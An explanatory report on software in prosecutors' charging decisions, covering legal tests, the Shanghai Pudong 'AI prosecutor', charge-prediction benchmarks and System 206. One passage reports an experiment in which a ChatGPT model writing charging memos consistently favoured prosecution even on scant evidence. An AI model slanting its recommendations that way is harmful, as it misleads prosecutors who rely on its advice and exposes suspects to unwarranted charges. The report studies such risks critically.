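# Algorithmic support and automation in prosecutors' charging decisions

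## What a prosecutor decides when charging a case

A charging decision is a prosecutor's decision to charge a suspect with particular offences, or to end or divert the case. The prosecutor makes it after the police have investigated and before a court hears any evidence. A declination is a decision not to charge a case that the police referred. Diversion means sending the suspect to a programme or setting a condition instead of prosecuting. According to the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, the internal guide for US federal prosecutors, the choice of charges effectively determines the range of possible penalties.

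Prosecutors' offices have begun to use software for parts of this work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026), an experiment with AI-written legal memos, notes that some American offices already use AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence. In China the prosecuting body is the procuratorate, which also approves arrests and supervises the legality of other agencies' work. *最高人民检察院工作报告* (Ying, 2026), the annual report by the head of the country's top procuratorate, mentions trials of a system that assists prosecutors throughout a criminal case. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge has to answer several different questions, so how much of the decision these tools take over depends on which questions they are used for.

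### One theft file

In an invented but ordinary case, a guard stops a 19-year-old woman outside a shop with a pair of headphones she has not paid for. She pushes him and he grazes his hand on a wall. The police send the prosecutor the guard's statement, camera footage, the price of the headphones, the woman's record (one earlier caution for theft) and a note of her interview, in which she said she was on the phone and forgot she was holding the headphones. Prosecutors receive large numbers of files like this one. According to Ying, Chinese procuratorates prosecuted 176,958 people for theft in 2025, more than for any other offence except dangerous driving.

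The prosecutor has to ask whether the conduct, if it happened as described, is a crime. *The law in action* (Hill, 2023), a lecture by the then Director of Public Prosecutions for England and Wales, uses theft as one example. Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another, intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. The headphones are clearly property that belonged to the shop, so the dispute is about dishonesty and intention. If the woman did forget about them, she was neither dishonest nor intending to deprive the shop of them permanently. Of all the steps, matching facts to a definition looks most like something a machine could learn.

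The prosecutor must separately decide whether the evidence is strong enough to charge. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Code for Crown Prosecutors* requires a "realistic prospect of conviction", meaning that an objective, impartial and reasonable jury, bench of magistrates or judge, properly directed on the law, is more likely than not to convict. The courts' standard is higher, since they may convict only if they are sure. The prosecutor considers whether the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible, what the defence will argue, and whether other material could affect the prospect of conviction, including unexamined material held by the police. Here the prosecutor would check whether the footage shows a phone in the woman's hand, and ask the shop for footage from a second camera if the police collected it from only one. A case that fails the evidential test must stop, however serious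 it is.

The jury in that test is an ideal one. American federal prosecutors, too, must believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to obtain and sustain a conviction. But the Justice Department lets them bring charges even when they expect a real jury to acquit because the defendant is popular. A statistical forecast of local juries' verdicts in shoplifting cases would therefore predict something slightly different from what the prosecutor has to judge.

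If the evidence holds, the prosecutor has a choice of charge for the push. Battery, the intentional or reckless use of unlawful force, carries at most six months in prison, and assault occasioning actual bodily harm carries up to five years. Under the guidance Hill described, grazes and minor bruises generally point to battery, and a damaged tooth or a cut that needs stitches to actual bodily harm. These distinctions, which are not law, exist so that the same injury leads to the same charge across the country. The grazed hand suggests theft and battery, or perhaps theft alone, because the Crown Prosecution Service wants charges that reflect the seriousness of the offending, give the court adequate powers and keep the case simple to present. Its prosecutors may settle for the lesser charge where that meets the interests of justice, but they may never add charges to pressure a defendant into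 pleading guilty.

Federal prosecutors in the United States start from a harsher default, although a shop theft there would normally go to a local office. In the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), the Attorney General told federal prosecutors to assess each case individually but to pursue the most serious offence they can readily prove, unless the facts are unusual. Under the older *Principles*, they should also consider whether the resulting sentence would be proportionate. A supervisor must review the choice, and all but the most routine indictments should come with a memorandum that lists the charging options and explains the choice. Software is now available to draft that memorandum.

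In England and Wales, a prosecutor who has a provable offence and a suitable charge must still decide whether prosecution is in the public interest. This is the second stage of the Crown Prosecution Service's Full Code Test, after the evidential stage. The prosecutor considers the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, age and maturity, the harm to the victim, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is proportionate, and whether sources of information need protection. In the headphones case, the earlier caution and the push favour a charge. The woman's age counts against one, since the Code treats young adults as still maturing into their mid-twenties. So does the expense of a trial over a small theft, though expense alone cannot decide the question.

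Prosecutors don't add these factors up, because a single one can outweigh several others and the weight of each varies with the facts. Hill's figures for encouraging or assisting suicide suggest how much this stage can matter. He had to consider every case of that offence personally. Of 25 cases, 23 ended without a prosecution, 12 of them because of the public interest. The offence is unusual and the numbers are small, so they are no guide to theft, for which Hill gave the example of an 11-year-old who has stolen a chocolate bar for the first time.

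A prosecutor who decides against a trial chooses between diversion and declination. Some English out-of-court disposals, which are a form of diversion, require a clear admission of guilt. A woman who insists that she forgot about the headphones has not made one, so her best defence at trial could make her ineligible for these milder outcomes.

When deciding whether to seek a suspect's detention before trial, a prosecutor considers the risk that she will fail to return to court, interfere with witnesses or hurt somebody. The detention decision can also change the test for charging. Under the English Threshold Test, a prosecutor may charge on reasonable suspicion, before the evidence is complete, if the case is serious enough to need an immediate decision, identifiable further evidence should follow, there are substantial grounds to oppose bail and a charge is in the public interest. A case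 over a pair of headphones would not be nearly serious enough. In China, the procuratorate itself decides on detention, usually before it decides whether to prosecute. In 2025, procuratorates approved the arrest of 664,000 people and refused it for 326,000.

### Whether a provable case must go to court

England and the United States both let a prosecutor drop a case that could be won. Once there is probable cause, the low standard also required for an arrest warrant, an American federal prosecutor can investigate further, prosecute, leave the case to another jurisdiction, divert it, or decline it without further action. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025), traces this freedom to the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Courts read that duty as letting the executive set priorities, because no government has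 the resources to enforce every law against everyone.

Germany starts from the opposite principle. Section 152 of its Code of Criminal Procedure obliges prosecutors to act on all prosecutable offences for which there are sufficient factual indications, "except as otherwise provided by law" (English text in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Base de Datos de Legislación*). Section 153 provides one such exception, for petty offences. *The Legality Principle in German Criminal Investigation and Adjudication Procedures* (Karnowski, 2015) treats mandatory prosecution together with its exceptions. A German prosecutor might well drop the headphones case too, but would need a statutory exception, whereas an English prosecutor needs a reasoned view of the public interest.

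Chinese law falls somewhere between the two. A procuratorate must not prosecute when the conduct is not a crime or the evidence is insufficient. In one case of the first kind, prosecutors in Zhejiang province found that a man whom the police had accused of intentional injury had acted in self-defence. In a provable case against an adult, the main ground for non-prosecution (the Chinese term for declination) is that the offence is too minor to need criminal punishment. Suspects under 18 can also receive conditional non-prosecution, which sets a probation of six months to a year. It covers certain offences likely to bring a year in prison or less, where the case meets the conditions for prosecution and the young person shows remorse. Procuratorates used it for 16,008 people in 2025. By the time of Ying's report, they had dropped the cases of 6,676 of them and prosecuted 196, and the rest were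 still on probation.

Prosecutors use these powers regularly. Ying put the year's totals at about 1.404 million people prosecuted and 347,000 not prosecuted, so roughly one decision in five was not to prosecute. The relief is often partial, however, as procuratorates also recommended administrative penalties for 141,000 people they had not prosecuted.

Courts in the United States hardly supervise charging decisions. The Supreme Court has held that, as long as there is probable cause, the prosecutor generally decides whether to prosecute and on what charge. A defendant can allege selective prosecution on a ground such as race, but must bring clear evidence of both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. Vindictive prosecution, meaning retaliation for using a legal right, is also hard to prove. Both claims challenge a decision to charge, and the Congressional Research Service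 observes that limits on prosecutors' discretion tend to apply to those decisions and seldom to decisions to decline. The *Principles of Federal Prosecution* can't be enforced in court either. A federal prosecutor who declines a case should tell the investigating agency why and record the reasons in the office files.

Elsewhere, people can ask the prosecutor's office to reconsider. Victims in England and Wales can request a review of certain decisions not to prosecute through a Crown Prosecution Service scheme. Chinese police can ask a procuratorate to reconsider a refusal to arrest or prosecute. In 2025, procuratorates changed their decisions on 159 people after such requests, a tiny number compared with that year's refusals. A defence lawyer and a judge will probably examine a bad charge, but a bad decision not to charge may never be reviewed, whether or not a computer program contributed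 to it.

### Two kinds of refusal

The discussion so far has covered refusals on the merits, in which a prosecutor declines a case from the police after concluding that the conduct is not an offence, the evidence is too weak, or a prosecution would do no good. Prosecutors have tests for making these decisions and usually record their reasons.

A prosecutor can also refuse a superior's instruction, for example to charge the woman with actual bodily harm because the shop's owner has influential friends. Prosecution offices are hierarchies, and in many of them superiors can direct how a case should go. Their instructions may well be sound, as in a case Ying described where investigators had forged a tip-off against staff of a company in another province, and the top procuratorate guided a local one to drop the case. But when an instruction is improper, the lawyer who has to sign the document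 or stand up in court may be the last person able to stop it.

Lawyers have little protection for that second kind of refusal, and in the United States they now have less. In the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States* (2025), the Attorney General threatened to discipline or dismiss lawyers who decline to sign a brief or appear in court because of "personal political views or judgments". Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reported that the memo overrode a widespread practice of excusing lawyers on personal moral grounds. An executive order strengthened the policy a couple of weeks later, according to Pierga (2026), in *Do or Be Dismissed*. A lawyer who thinks the evidence is insufficient has a different kind of reason for refusing, but a superior who disagrees may treat the refusal as a failure to follow instructions.

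### Five degrees of delegation

Software can take over a little or a lot of each step, from preparing paperwork to making decisions without human supervision. The headphones file can illustrate each degree of delegation.

| What the software does | In the theft file | What the prosecutor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares documents | Types up the guard's recorded statement and fills in the form for a charge that the prosecutor has chosen | Makes every choice |
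| Selects what the prosecutor sees | Cuts two hours of footage to forty seconds at the exit | Makes every choice, on evidence that the software picked |
| Recommends an outcome | Proposes theft and battery in a memo | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Sets an outcome that stands unless changed | Marks the file "charge: theft" and sends it to court on Friday unless somebody edits it | Steps in, if there is time |
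| Decides alone | Issues the charge without anyone opening the file | Nothing |

The degree of automation can differ from step to step within one office, and it is not always clear from a product's description. Pulvino and colleagues quote a company whose tool "prepares a first draft of potential charges". A draft that names the charges is also a recommendation, even though the description makes it sound like paperwork. In their experiment, a ChatGPT model wrote memos on real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences, and it consistently favoured prosecution, even on scant evidence. They worry about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

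A prosecutor can see a recommendation and go back to the file if they distrust it. It is harder to notice when software that selects evidence has left out something important. If the forty seconds of footage omit the moment when the woman was talking on her phone, the prosecutor may read the remaining evidence carefully, feel no pressure from the software, and still charge her.

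## Predicting the charge from the facts: the Shanghai Pudong "AI prosecutor"

In December 2021 a group of Chinese researchers claimed to have automated the step in which a prosecutor matches the facts to an offence. Chen's English-language report in the South China Morning Post, *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges*, described a machine that could file a charge from a verbal description of a case with more than 97 per cent accuracy. The Shanghai Pudong People's Procuratorate, the country's busiest district prosecution office, had built and tested it. The lead scientist, Shi Yong, directed a big-data laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He and his colleagues wrote in the Chinese journal *Management Review* that the system could "replace prosecutors in the decision-making process to a certain extent". The details that follow come from press reports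 of that paper, not the paper itself.

According to *'More than 97% accuracy'*, The Korea Times' full-length version of the same story, the team trained the system on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. The software used a written case description to identify 1,000 "traits" for each suspect, most of which were too small or abstract to make sense to a person. It then chose among Shanghai's eight most common offences: theft, fraud, credit card fraud, intentional injury, dangerous driving, illegal gambling businesses, obstruction of officials, and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". System 206, a tool many Chinese prosecutors already used, would then assess the evidence. The team expected later versions to recognise rarer offences and to bring several charges against one suspect.

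The reports differ on how the team used the 17,000 cases. The earlier story says the team trained the system on them, while Science and Technology Daily's *AI Prosecutor Gets Better at Handling Crime* (2022) says the team tested it on them. This matters for the accuracy figure because a model can do very well on its training files by memorising them, so its accuracy is informative only on files the developers kept out of training. Neither report gives the size of a separate test set, its mix of offences or the accuracy for each offence. Science and Technology Daily also says the system judges whether a person is guilty, a far larger claim than that it can name a charge, and nothing else in the coverage supports it.

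There are no known reports of the system handling live cases. The Decoder's *Robo prosecutor* described it as still in testing. AI Justice Atlas' *China*, an Oxford University survey of AI tools in the country's justice system, names System 206 and eleven other tools but no Pudong charging system, though it includes a catch-all entry for "specialised systems". The office may have dropped the project or merged it into something else. Shanghai has since joined a national pilot of newer software, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Pilot program for building smart procuratorates launched* (2025).

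### From a description to a charge

Charge prediction is a machine-learning task in which a model predicts the offence from the facts of a case. Most researchers treat it as text classification, according to *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The model takes text as input and assigns it one label from a fixed set, as in sorting email into folders.

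The software turns the description into numbers, called features. A simple feature might count how often the word "shop" occurs. Newer models produce features that correspond to no particular word. These are probably the traits that the reports describe as too abstract for people. For each offence on its list, the model then multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. During training, it compares its answers with the charges recorded in old cases and adjusts the weights so that its answers match those charges more closely.

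A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If s₁ to s₈ are the scores for eight offences, the probability of offence k is

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₈))

and the offence with the highest probability becomes the prediction. The press reports do not say which method the Pudong team used, but most classifiers of this type end with something similar.

With this formula, evidence in a suspect's favour on one charge makes the other charges look more likely. Suppose a model with the Pudong list scores the headphones case from the previous section 4 for theft, 2 for intentional injury (because of the push), 1 for picking quarrels and 0 for the other five charges. The formula gives theft 78 per cent, injury 11 and picking quarrels 4, with the remaining 7 per cent spread over the rest. Now suppose the theft score drops to 3 because the description adds that camera footage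 shows the woman talking on her phone as she walked out. Theft falls to 57 per cent but remains the most likely charge. Injury rises to 21 per cent, although nothing new has emerged about the push, because the eight probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

### Scores on Chinese court judgments

Much of the research on charge prediction uses CAIL2018, a public collection of Chinese criminal cases, each with a single defendant. It covers more than 200 charges, whereas the Pudong system covers eight. An and colleagues trained five models on a slightly extended version of the collection. The most accurate was Lawformer, a language model trained on Chinese legal cases. It predicted the right charge 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for an older model, TopJudge.

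Accuracy understates the gap between those two models because it counts files, so a model that does well on common offences scores well even if it fails on rare ones. Researchers therefore also report macro-F1, which gives every charge equal weight. For each charge, it combines precision (the share of files the model put under that charge that belonged there) with recall (the share of files belonging under that charge that the model found), and then averages the results over all charges. Lawformer's macro-F1 was 83.8 and TopJudge's was 60.6. For a similar reason, *LegalEvolver* (2026), which still uses CAIL2018 as one of its two tests, samples cases evenly across charges.

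General-purpose language models still make mistakes on this task. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested seven models current in the first half of 2026 on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 0.84, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.68. Small models trained on the task remain competitive. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that BERT, a small, older language model, scored 88.45 on CAIL data. The paper's own method scored 89.31, and the larger Qwen3-14B, which had no training on the task, scored 68.02.

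Pudong's 97 per cent is higher than all of these, but choosing among eight common offences is much easier than choosing among 200. The mix of offences also affects the score. If picking quarrels made up 3 per cent of the test files, a model could get every one of those wrong and still score 97 per cent. The Pudong team also left files with several charges for later. Researchers have since built tests for such files, including *MultiJustice* (2025), which requires models to predict all the charges against each defendant.

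### Files that should not lead to a charge

Court judgments leave out the cases that prosecutors declined. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for cases that humans chose to pursue, so a model cannot learn from the rest. Chinese courts also rarely acquit. Lu and colleagues cite an acquittal rate below 0.1 per cent in public prosecutions since 2010, so nearly every judgment concerns someone whom both a prosecutor and a court considered guilty. A model trained on these judgments has hardly any examples of innocent suspects.

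As the press described it, the Pudong system could output only the eight offences, and no account mentions a "no charge" option. Such closed lists are common in the research. *LAiW* (2023), a set of tests for Chinese legal language models, includes the defendant's guilt or innocence in its definition of criminal judgment prediction, but its charge question allows only theft, intentional injury or a drug offence as answers.

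Suppose the police refer 1,000 files and prosecutors should decline 200 of them, about the proportion Chinese procuratorates declined in 2025. A model that can only name offences gets all 200 wrong. If it names the right offence in 97 per cent of the other 800, it gets 776 right, or 77.6 per cent of all the files. Perfect knowledge of offences would correct only 24 of its 224 mistakes, those where the person should face a different charge. The other 200 are charges against people who should face none.

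Shi's team could fairly reply that the machine was never meant to work alone, and that a prosecutor or System 206 would remove the 200. If so, 97 per cent may accurately describe the machine's share of the work. But checking the evidence would not catch every case that should be dropped, because a prosecutor can decline a fully proven case when the offence is minor. Somebody would still have to read the file with that possibility in mind.

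Adding an "innocent" answer is difficult. An and colleagues looked for innocent suspects among the non-prosecution decisions on the procuratorates' public website. Two law graduates read the cases and kept 462, because prosecutors had dropped most of the others for reasons other than innocence, such as the suspect's death. The researchers added these cases to CAIL2018 and trained their models on the combined data. Then they took descriptions of cases under seven easily confused charges and deleted every sentence about one of the four elements that Chinese doctrine requires for a crime: who acted, what interest they harmed, what they did and their state of mind. With an element missing, the models should have switched to "innocent", but they kept the original charge between 57 and 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the element. Without the sentences about the suspect's state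 of mind, Lawformer still predicted the original charge in 88 per cent of cases.

The test is a little harsh, since a human reader might infer intention from the facts that remain. The result is still a concern for the woman with the headphones, whose whole defence is about her state of mind.

Lu and colleagues built a more direct test from 4,630 decisions that Chinese procuratorates published between 2014 and 2026. The model must classify each case as prosecution or one of three kinds of non-prosecution: the evidence is insufficient, the law excludes liability, or the suspect is guilty but the prosecutor waives punishment. The table gives F1 scores for the study's five closed models, where 1 is perfect.

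| Model | Naming the charge (CAIL2018) | Choosing among the four decisions | "Prosecute" only | "Guilty, but decline" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Every model did worse with four possible answers than with 200, although fewer options should make the task easier. Part of the drop comes from the scarcity of declinations in the data. When declinations are rare, mislabeling even a few of the many prosecutions as declinations sharply lowers precision for that answer. On a small balanced sample, with 25 files for each decision, Gemini scored about 0.81. Procuratorates publish a much smaller share of their non-prosecution decisions than of their indictments, so the mix of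 decisions in real caseloads probably lies between those of the two samples. The models were still weak on discretionary declinations in the balanced sample, and Lu and colleagues did not remove this weakness by giving them more time to reason, adding legal definitions or showing them examples.

Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on more declined cases did not help either, because it learned to predict declination more often without learning when that was correct. The researchers rewarded the model for each correct answer and raised the share of discretionary declinations in its training files to 55 per cent. It then found 95 per cent of such cases in the test, up from 16 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the files it put in this category belonged there, down from 37 per cent.

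Even a model that had learned when prosecutors decline to prosecute would reflect the practice of the period its training files came from. 王, 李 and 郭 (2022), writing in the Procuratorate Daily, list five articles of the Criminal Procedure Law under which a prosecutor can decline, and describe how "careful prosecution" became national policy in 2021. The policy favours declining borderline cases. Nationally, the share of cases that procuratorates declined rose from 9.5 per cent in 2019 to 26.3 per cent in 2022. Shi's training files ended in 2020, so they mostly reflect the earlier, stricter practice.

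### Who writes the description

The model's input is another reason for caution about the 97 per cent figure. A charge prediction model works from an account of the events that an official wrote after the investigation, often with a particular offence in mind. *LexPilot* (2026), a test built around laypeople's questions, notes that prediction methods generally assume professionally written case descriptions.

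An officer who thinks the woman is a thief may write that she "concealed the headphones and left without paying", while one who believes her may write that she "walked out while on the phone, still holding the headphones". The first version already contains most of the legal conclusion, so a model that predicts "theft" from it has largely reproduced the officer's opinion. If the officer was wrong and the prosecutor agreed with the officer, the model will look just as accurate as if the officer had been right.

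Lu and colleagues encountered a crude form of this when they prepared their test. Some published fact sections contained stock phrases saying that the evidence was lawful, true and sufficient, which rule out a declination for weak evidence before the model has processed any. Legal experts removed these phrases. It is much harder to remove the effects of what a writer chose to emphasize or omit, and the reports on the Pudong system do not say which officials wrote its descriptions or at what stage. If the Pudong team took the descriptions from indictments, the prosecutor had already chosen the charge before writing the text.

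### Theft and "picking quarrels"

The Pudong list mixes very different kinds of offence. A reviewer can check the definition of theft against the case file without knowing how earlier prosecutors handled such cases. Picking quarrels and provoking trouble is a public-order offence that The Korea Times calls a catch-all charge often used to stifle dissent. Article 293 of China's Criminal Law applies it to conduct as varied as beating people at will, intimidating them, damaging property and causing serious disorder in a public place. The same fight could be charged as intentional injury or as picking quarrels, and both offences are on the list.

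Overlapping offences are hard for models in general. *AR-BENCH* (2026) names easily confused charges as one of two core problems that judgment prediction has yet to solve. To find out why, An and colleagues took cases of forcible seizure, which becomes robbery if the offender carries a weapon, and added a weapon to the description. BERT kept the old charge in only 14.5 per cent of cases when the weapon was a knife, but in 88 per cent when it was a baton. The two weapons make the same legal difference, but knives appear far more often in robbery cases, and the model had apparently learned to associate the word with robbery instead of learning the rule. Similarly, in cases where thieves turned violent, BERT usually detected a switchblade but missed pepper spray.

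An elastic offence like picking quarrels has hardly any rule for a model to learn. The main evidence of what counts as picking quarrels is what prosecutors have charged as picking quarrels, so a model's accuracy on it measures little more than agreement with them. If prosecutors had used the charge against people who criticised local officials online, a model would have to charge such people to be scored as correct. With theft, a reviewer could at least use the definition to show that the old charge was a mistake.

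The scope of elastic offences also changes over time. A prosecutor in Guangzhou, speaking anonymously to The Korea Times' source, objected that such a system could base charges only on previous experience and could not foresee how the public would react to a case in a changing society. That objection has considerable force in a case over a street protest or a rude post about the police, but little in a case over a pair of headphones.

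### Workload and responsibility

Shi argued that the system would reduce prosecutors' workload by handling common cases, leaving them free for difficult ones. It could run on an ordinary desktop computer, whereas other language software often needed large machines that prosecutors' offices did not have. With about 1.4 million people prosecuted in a year, even a small saving of time on each file would add up, but the reports give no figure for hours saved. In a routine theft or drink-driving case, reading the evidence probably takes longer than naming the offence, and System 206 and people still did that work.

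Another argument for charge prediction is consistency, which has some value and is also the purpose of the English guidance on minor injuries. Two prosecutors may charge the same facts differently, whereas a fixed model gives the same description the same charge every time. But two officers will seldom describe the same incident in the same words, and the knife and baton results show that models can treat legally identical cases differently because of one word.

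Opinion within the procuratorates seems more cautious than Shi's phrase about replacing prosecutors. 费 and 吴 (2025), also in the Procuratorate Daily, want AI to relieve prosecutors of repetitive work so they can concentrate on the core decisions, and warn of opaque algorithms, biased data and blurred responsibility. Naming the charge is one of those core decisions. The Guangzhou prosecutor asked whether the prosecutor, the machine or the designer of the algorithm answers for the machine's mistakes. If a system with a 3 per cent error rate had named the charge for everyone prosecuted in China in 2025, about 42,000 people would have faced the wrong one. The system's 1,000 features make no sense to a person, so a prosecutor who had approved those charges could hardly use the features to explain them.

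The same prosecutor accepted that AI might help to detect mistakes. (Science and Technology Daily attributes a nearly identical remark to Shi himself, so it is unclear who said it first.) *Legal knowledge management for prosecutors based on judgment prediction and error analysis* (Chien, Chang and Sun, 2023) develops a version of that idea using Taiwanese indictments. Its model makes a prediction from the indictment, and a mismatch with the prosecution's own choice alerts the prosecutor to a possible error. The prosecutor has therefore already chosen a charge and given reasons for it before the software makes its prediction.

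## What Chinese procuratorates use in practice

Prosecutors in Shanghai use System 206 on live cases, whereas The Decoder described the Pudong prototype as still in testing. The technology company iFlytek developed System 206 with courts, procuratorates and police, according to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*. It was used in more than 31,000 criminal cases between its launch in July 2017 and April 2019, according to a Shanghai Law Society count reported in Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019).

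Most descriptions of System 206 come from officials. The main outside study, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), by the legal scholars Wu and Lin, analysed three situations in which prosecutors and judges use the system. Wu and Lin summarised the results in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). They write that Shanghai is expected to use the system in all its criminal cases. Other places have their own software, because courts and procuratorates across China began building separate platforms (Guo and Yang, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, 2025). Findings about System 206 therefore cover only part of the 1.404 million prosecutions and 664,000 approved arrests that procuratorates reported for 2025.

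### Four functions of System 206

The developers started with homicide cases. China Daily (2017), citing a commentary on the news site Thepaper.cn, reported that they had analysed 591 of these from the previous five years and derived uniform standards for police, prosecutors and courts. The system flashed a "red light" when somebody mishandled a case. It was to have 20 functions, including help with deciding whom to arrest and on what grounds to charge them. Wu and Lin's summary covers evidence, detention, similar cases and sentences, but includes no function that picks the charge.

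| Function | What goes in | What the prosecutor sees | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence check | The statements, confessions and other evidence in the file | Warnings about defects, contradictions and breaks in the chain of evidence | Selects what the prosecutor sees |
| Arrest assessment | Details of the case and the suspect | A suggestion to detain the suspect or not | Recommends an outcome |
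| Similar cases | The same details, compared with a database of millions of cases | Earlier cases and how they ended | Selects what the prosecutor sees, and comes close to recommending |
| Proposed sentence | More than 50 variables, such as employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect | A predicted sentence or range | Recommends an outcome |

Cui Yadong, the president of the Shanghai Law Society, told Xinhua that the system can check the logic of the chain of evidence and point out flaws. Global Times' *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice* adds that it can instantly detect contradictions between a suspect's confessions. These are official claims, and Wu and Lin list the accuracy of the system's outputs as one of its critical problems.

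Contradictions of this kind can decide a case. Ying describes a 2009 robbery in which somebody killed a mother and daughter in their shop. The police asked prosecutors in Gansu province to approve the arrest of a man named Zhao who had confessed. The prosecutors refused because his confession contained obvious contradictions and because two bloodstains at the scene came from neither him nor the victims. Fifteen years later the blood matched another man, and a court has since convicted him and an accomplice. The Gansu prosecutors found the contradictions before System 206 existed, but a prosecutor with less time might well miss them.

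A consistent file can still be wrong, though. System 206 also gives officers standardised guidance as they collect evidence, so a file that passes the check may show only that they followed the guidance. In the headphones case, the software could flag that the guard and the camera footage give different times, but it would be unlikely to flag that nobody had collected footage from a second camera unless its standards for theft call for that footage.

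For arrests, the system also suggests an outcome. Wu and Lin write that it appears to reduce arbitrary detention, but their summary gives no figures for this. A suggestion about arrest can also affect the later charging decision. Ying reports that procuratorates organise quality reviews of cases in which they arrested a suspect and then did not prosecute. A prosecutor who has followed a mistaken suggestion to arrest someone therefore has a reason to charge that person, to avoid a review of the arrest.

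The functions that find similar cases and predict sentences rely on past verdicts, which leave out the cases that prosecutors declined. They might predict a small fine for the woman with the headphones, but the question of her sentence arises only after the prosecutor has decided to charge her.

### Faster cases and more agreement from judges

Wu and Lin obtained data from Shanghai's procuratorate and did fieldwork. Cases that prosecutors processed with AI took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it.

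The software may not have caused these differences, because the summary does not show that the two groups of cases were alike. It omits the number of cases and the reason prosecutors used the system for only some of them. If they used it mostly for drink-driving and simple theft, those cases would have finished sooner anyway, and judges would have had less reason to disagree with the proposed sentences.

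A difference in the mix of cases could explain the whole gap in acceptance rates. Suppose that judges accept 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 per cent in complicated ones, whether or not the software is used. If 86 per cent of the AI-assisted cases and 52 per cent of the others were simple, the overall acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8 and 65.6 per cent. These proportions are invented, and the true mix may have been much more even. Without a comparison of similar cases, or a trial that assigned the software at random, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the software.

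A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the recommendations are better. System 206 serves judges as well as prosecutors. If a judge consults the same prediction that the prosecutor used, the two will agree more often whether or not the prediction is good. And a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether prosecutors were right to bring charges, because all these recommendations concern people they had already decided to charge.

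The claim about time is easier to believe, because searching for precedents by hand is slow. But it is unclear whether the 23 per cent refers to a prosecutor's working hours or to the days between the start and end of a case, which can include weeks in a queue when nobody is working on it.

### Predictions in plea talks

Chinese suspects who admit the offence and accept punishment can receive a lighter sentence. According to Ying, 84.8 per cent of suspects admitted and accepted in this way at the procuratorate stage in 2025. Wu and Lin describe how prosecutors may use System 206 when negotiating with suspects. A prosecutor shows the suspect a predicted sentence of, say, three to five years in prison, and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea.

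A suspect can't easily tell whether the offer is good. Most earlier defendants also pleaded guilty, so their sentences already include the discount. Unless the model accounts for this, the prosecutor may be offering as a reward a discount that the predicted range already includes. Defence lawyers could raise this if they knew how the prediction was made, but they have no access to the system and can't challenge its algorithms, which the companies protect as trade secrets. Wu and Lin found that lawyers often don't even know that prosecutors are using the system.

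Wu and Lin also report that once prosecutors had seen the recommended sentence, they found it very difficult to depart from it, even when the details of the case might have justified doing so. This is anchoring, the influence of a first number on later judgments. The finding comes from fieldwork, and the summary doesn't include the size of the effect. The scholars suggest making judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This would make sense for prosecutors too, since those who first write down a sentence, or a decision to drop the case, can at least see afterwards whether the software changed their mind.

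Wu and Lin also found that the system makes it easier to avoid blame. When a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor, the judge, the developer or the algorithm could be blamed. They regard this as a serious problem for reforms meant to make individual officials accountable.

### The national programme since 2025

In April 2025 the Supreme People's Procuratorate started a national programme to build and test intelligent systems. According to a Shanghai purchasing document, the pilot plan uses a "1+N" model, in which the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the 1) and the provinces that qualify to take part (the N) pool hardware, software and staff. Together they develop applications for case handling, supervision, management and public services.

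Ying reported in March 2026 that trials were under way of two kinds of system, one that assists prosecutors throughout a criminal case and another for managing cases. He gave no results for either, but he did give figures for models that procuratorates use to search data for signs that other people or agencies have broken the law. Procuratorates had put 837 of these models online, which produced about 350,000 leads and 169,000 supervision cases. MLex's *China prosecutors embed big data, AI as digital supervision gains traction* (2026) describes four official white papers on digital tools in criminal, civil, administrative and public-interest work. Official enthusiasm for AI in procuratorates therefore extends well beyond charging.

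On 18 March 2026 the Supreme People's Procuratorate (SPP) held a national video conference in Hubei province on filling in case files automatically. Zhang Xueqiao, a deputy prosecutor general, urged procuratorates to use the technology on a large scale. *SPP advances intelligent prosecution for high-quality case handling* (SPP, 2026) reports that the meeting called for more computing power, standardised electronic files and better knowledge databases. It also reports that participants "widely recognized" that Hubei's tools reduced the burden on front-line staff, but it includes no measurements to support this.

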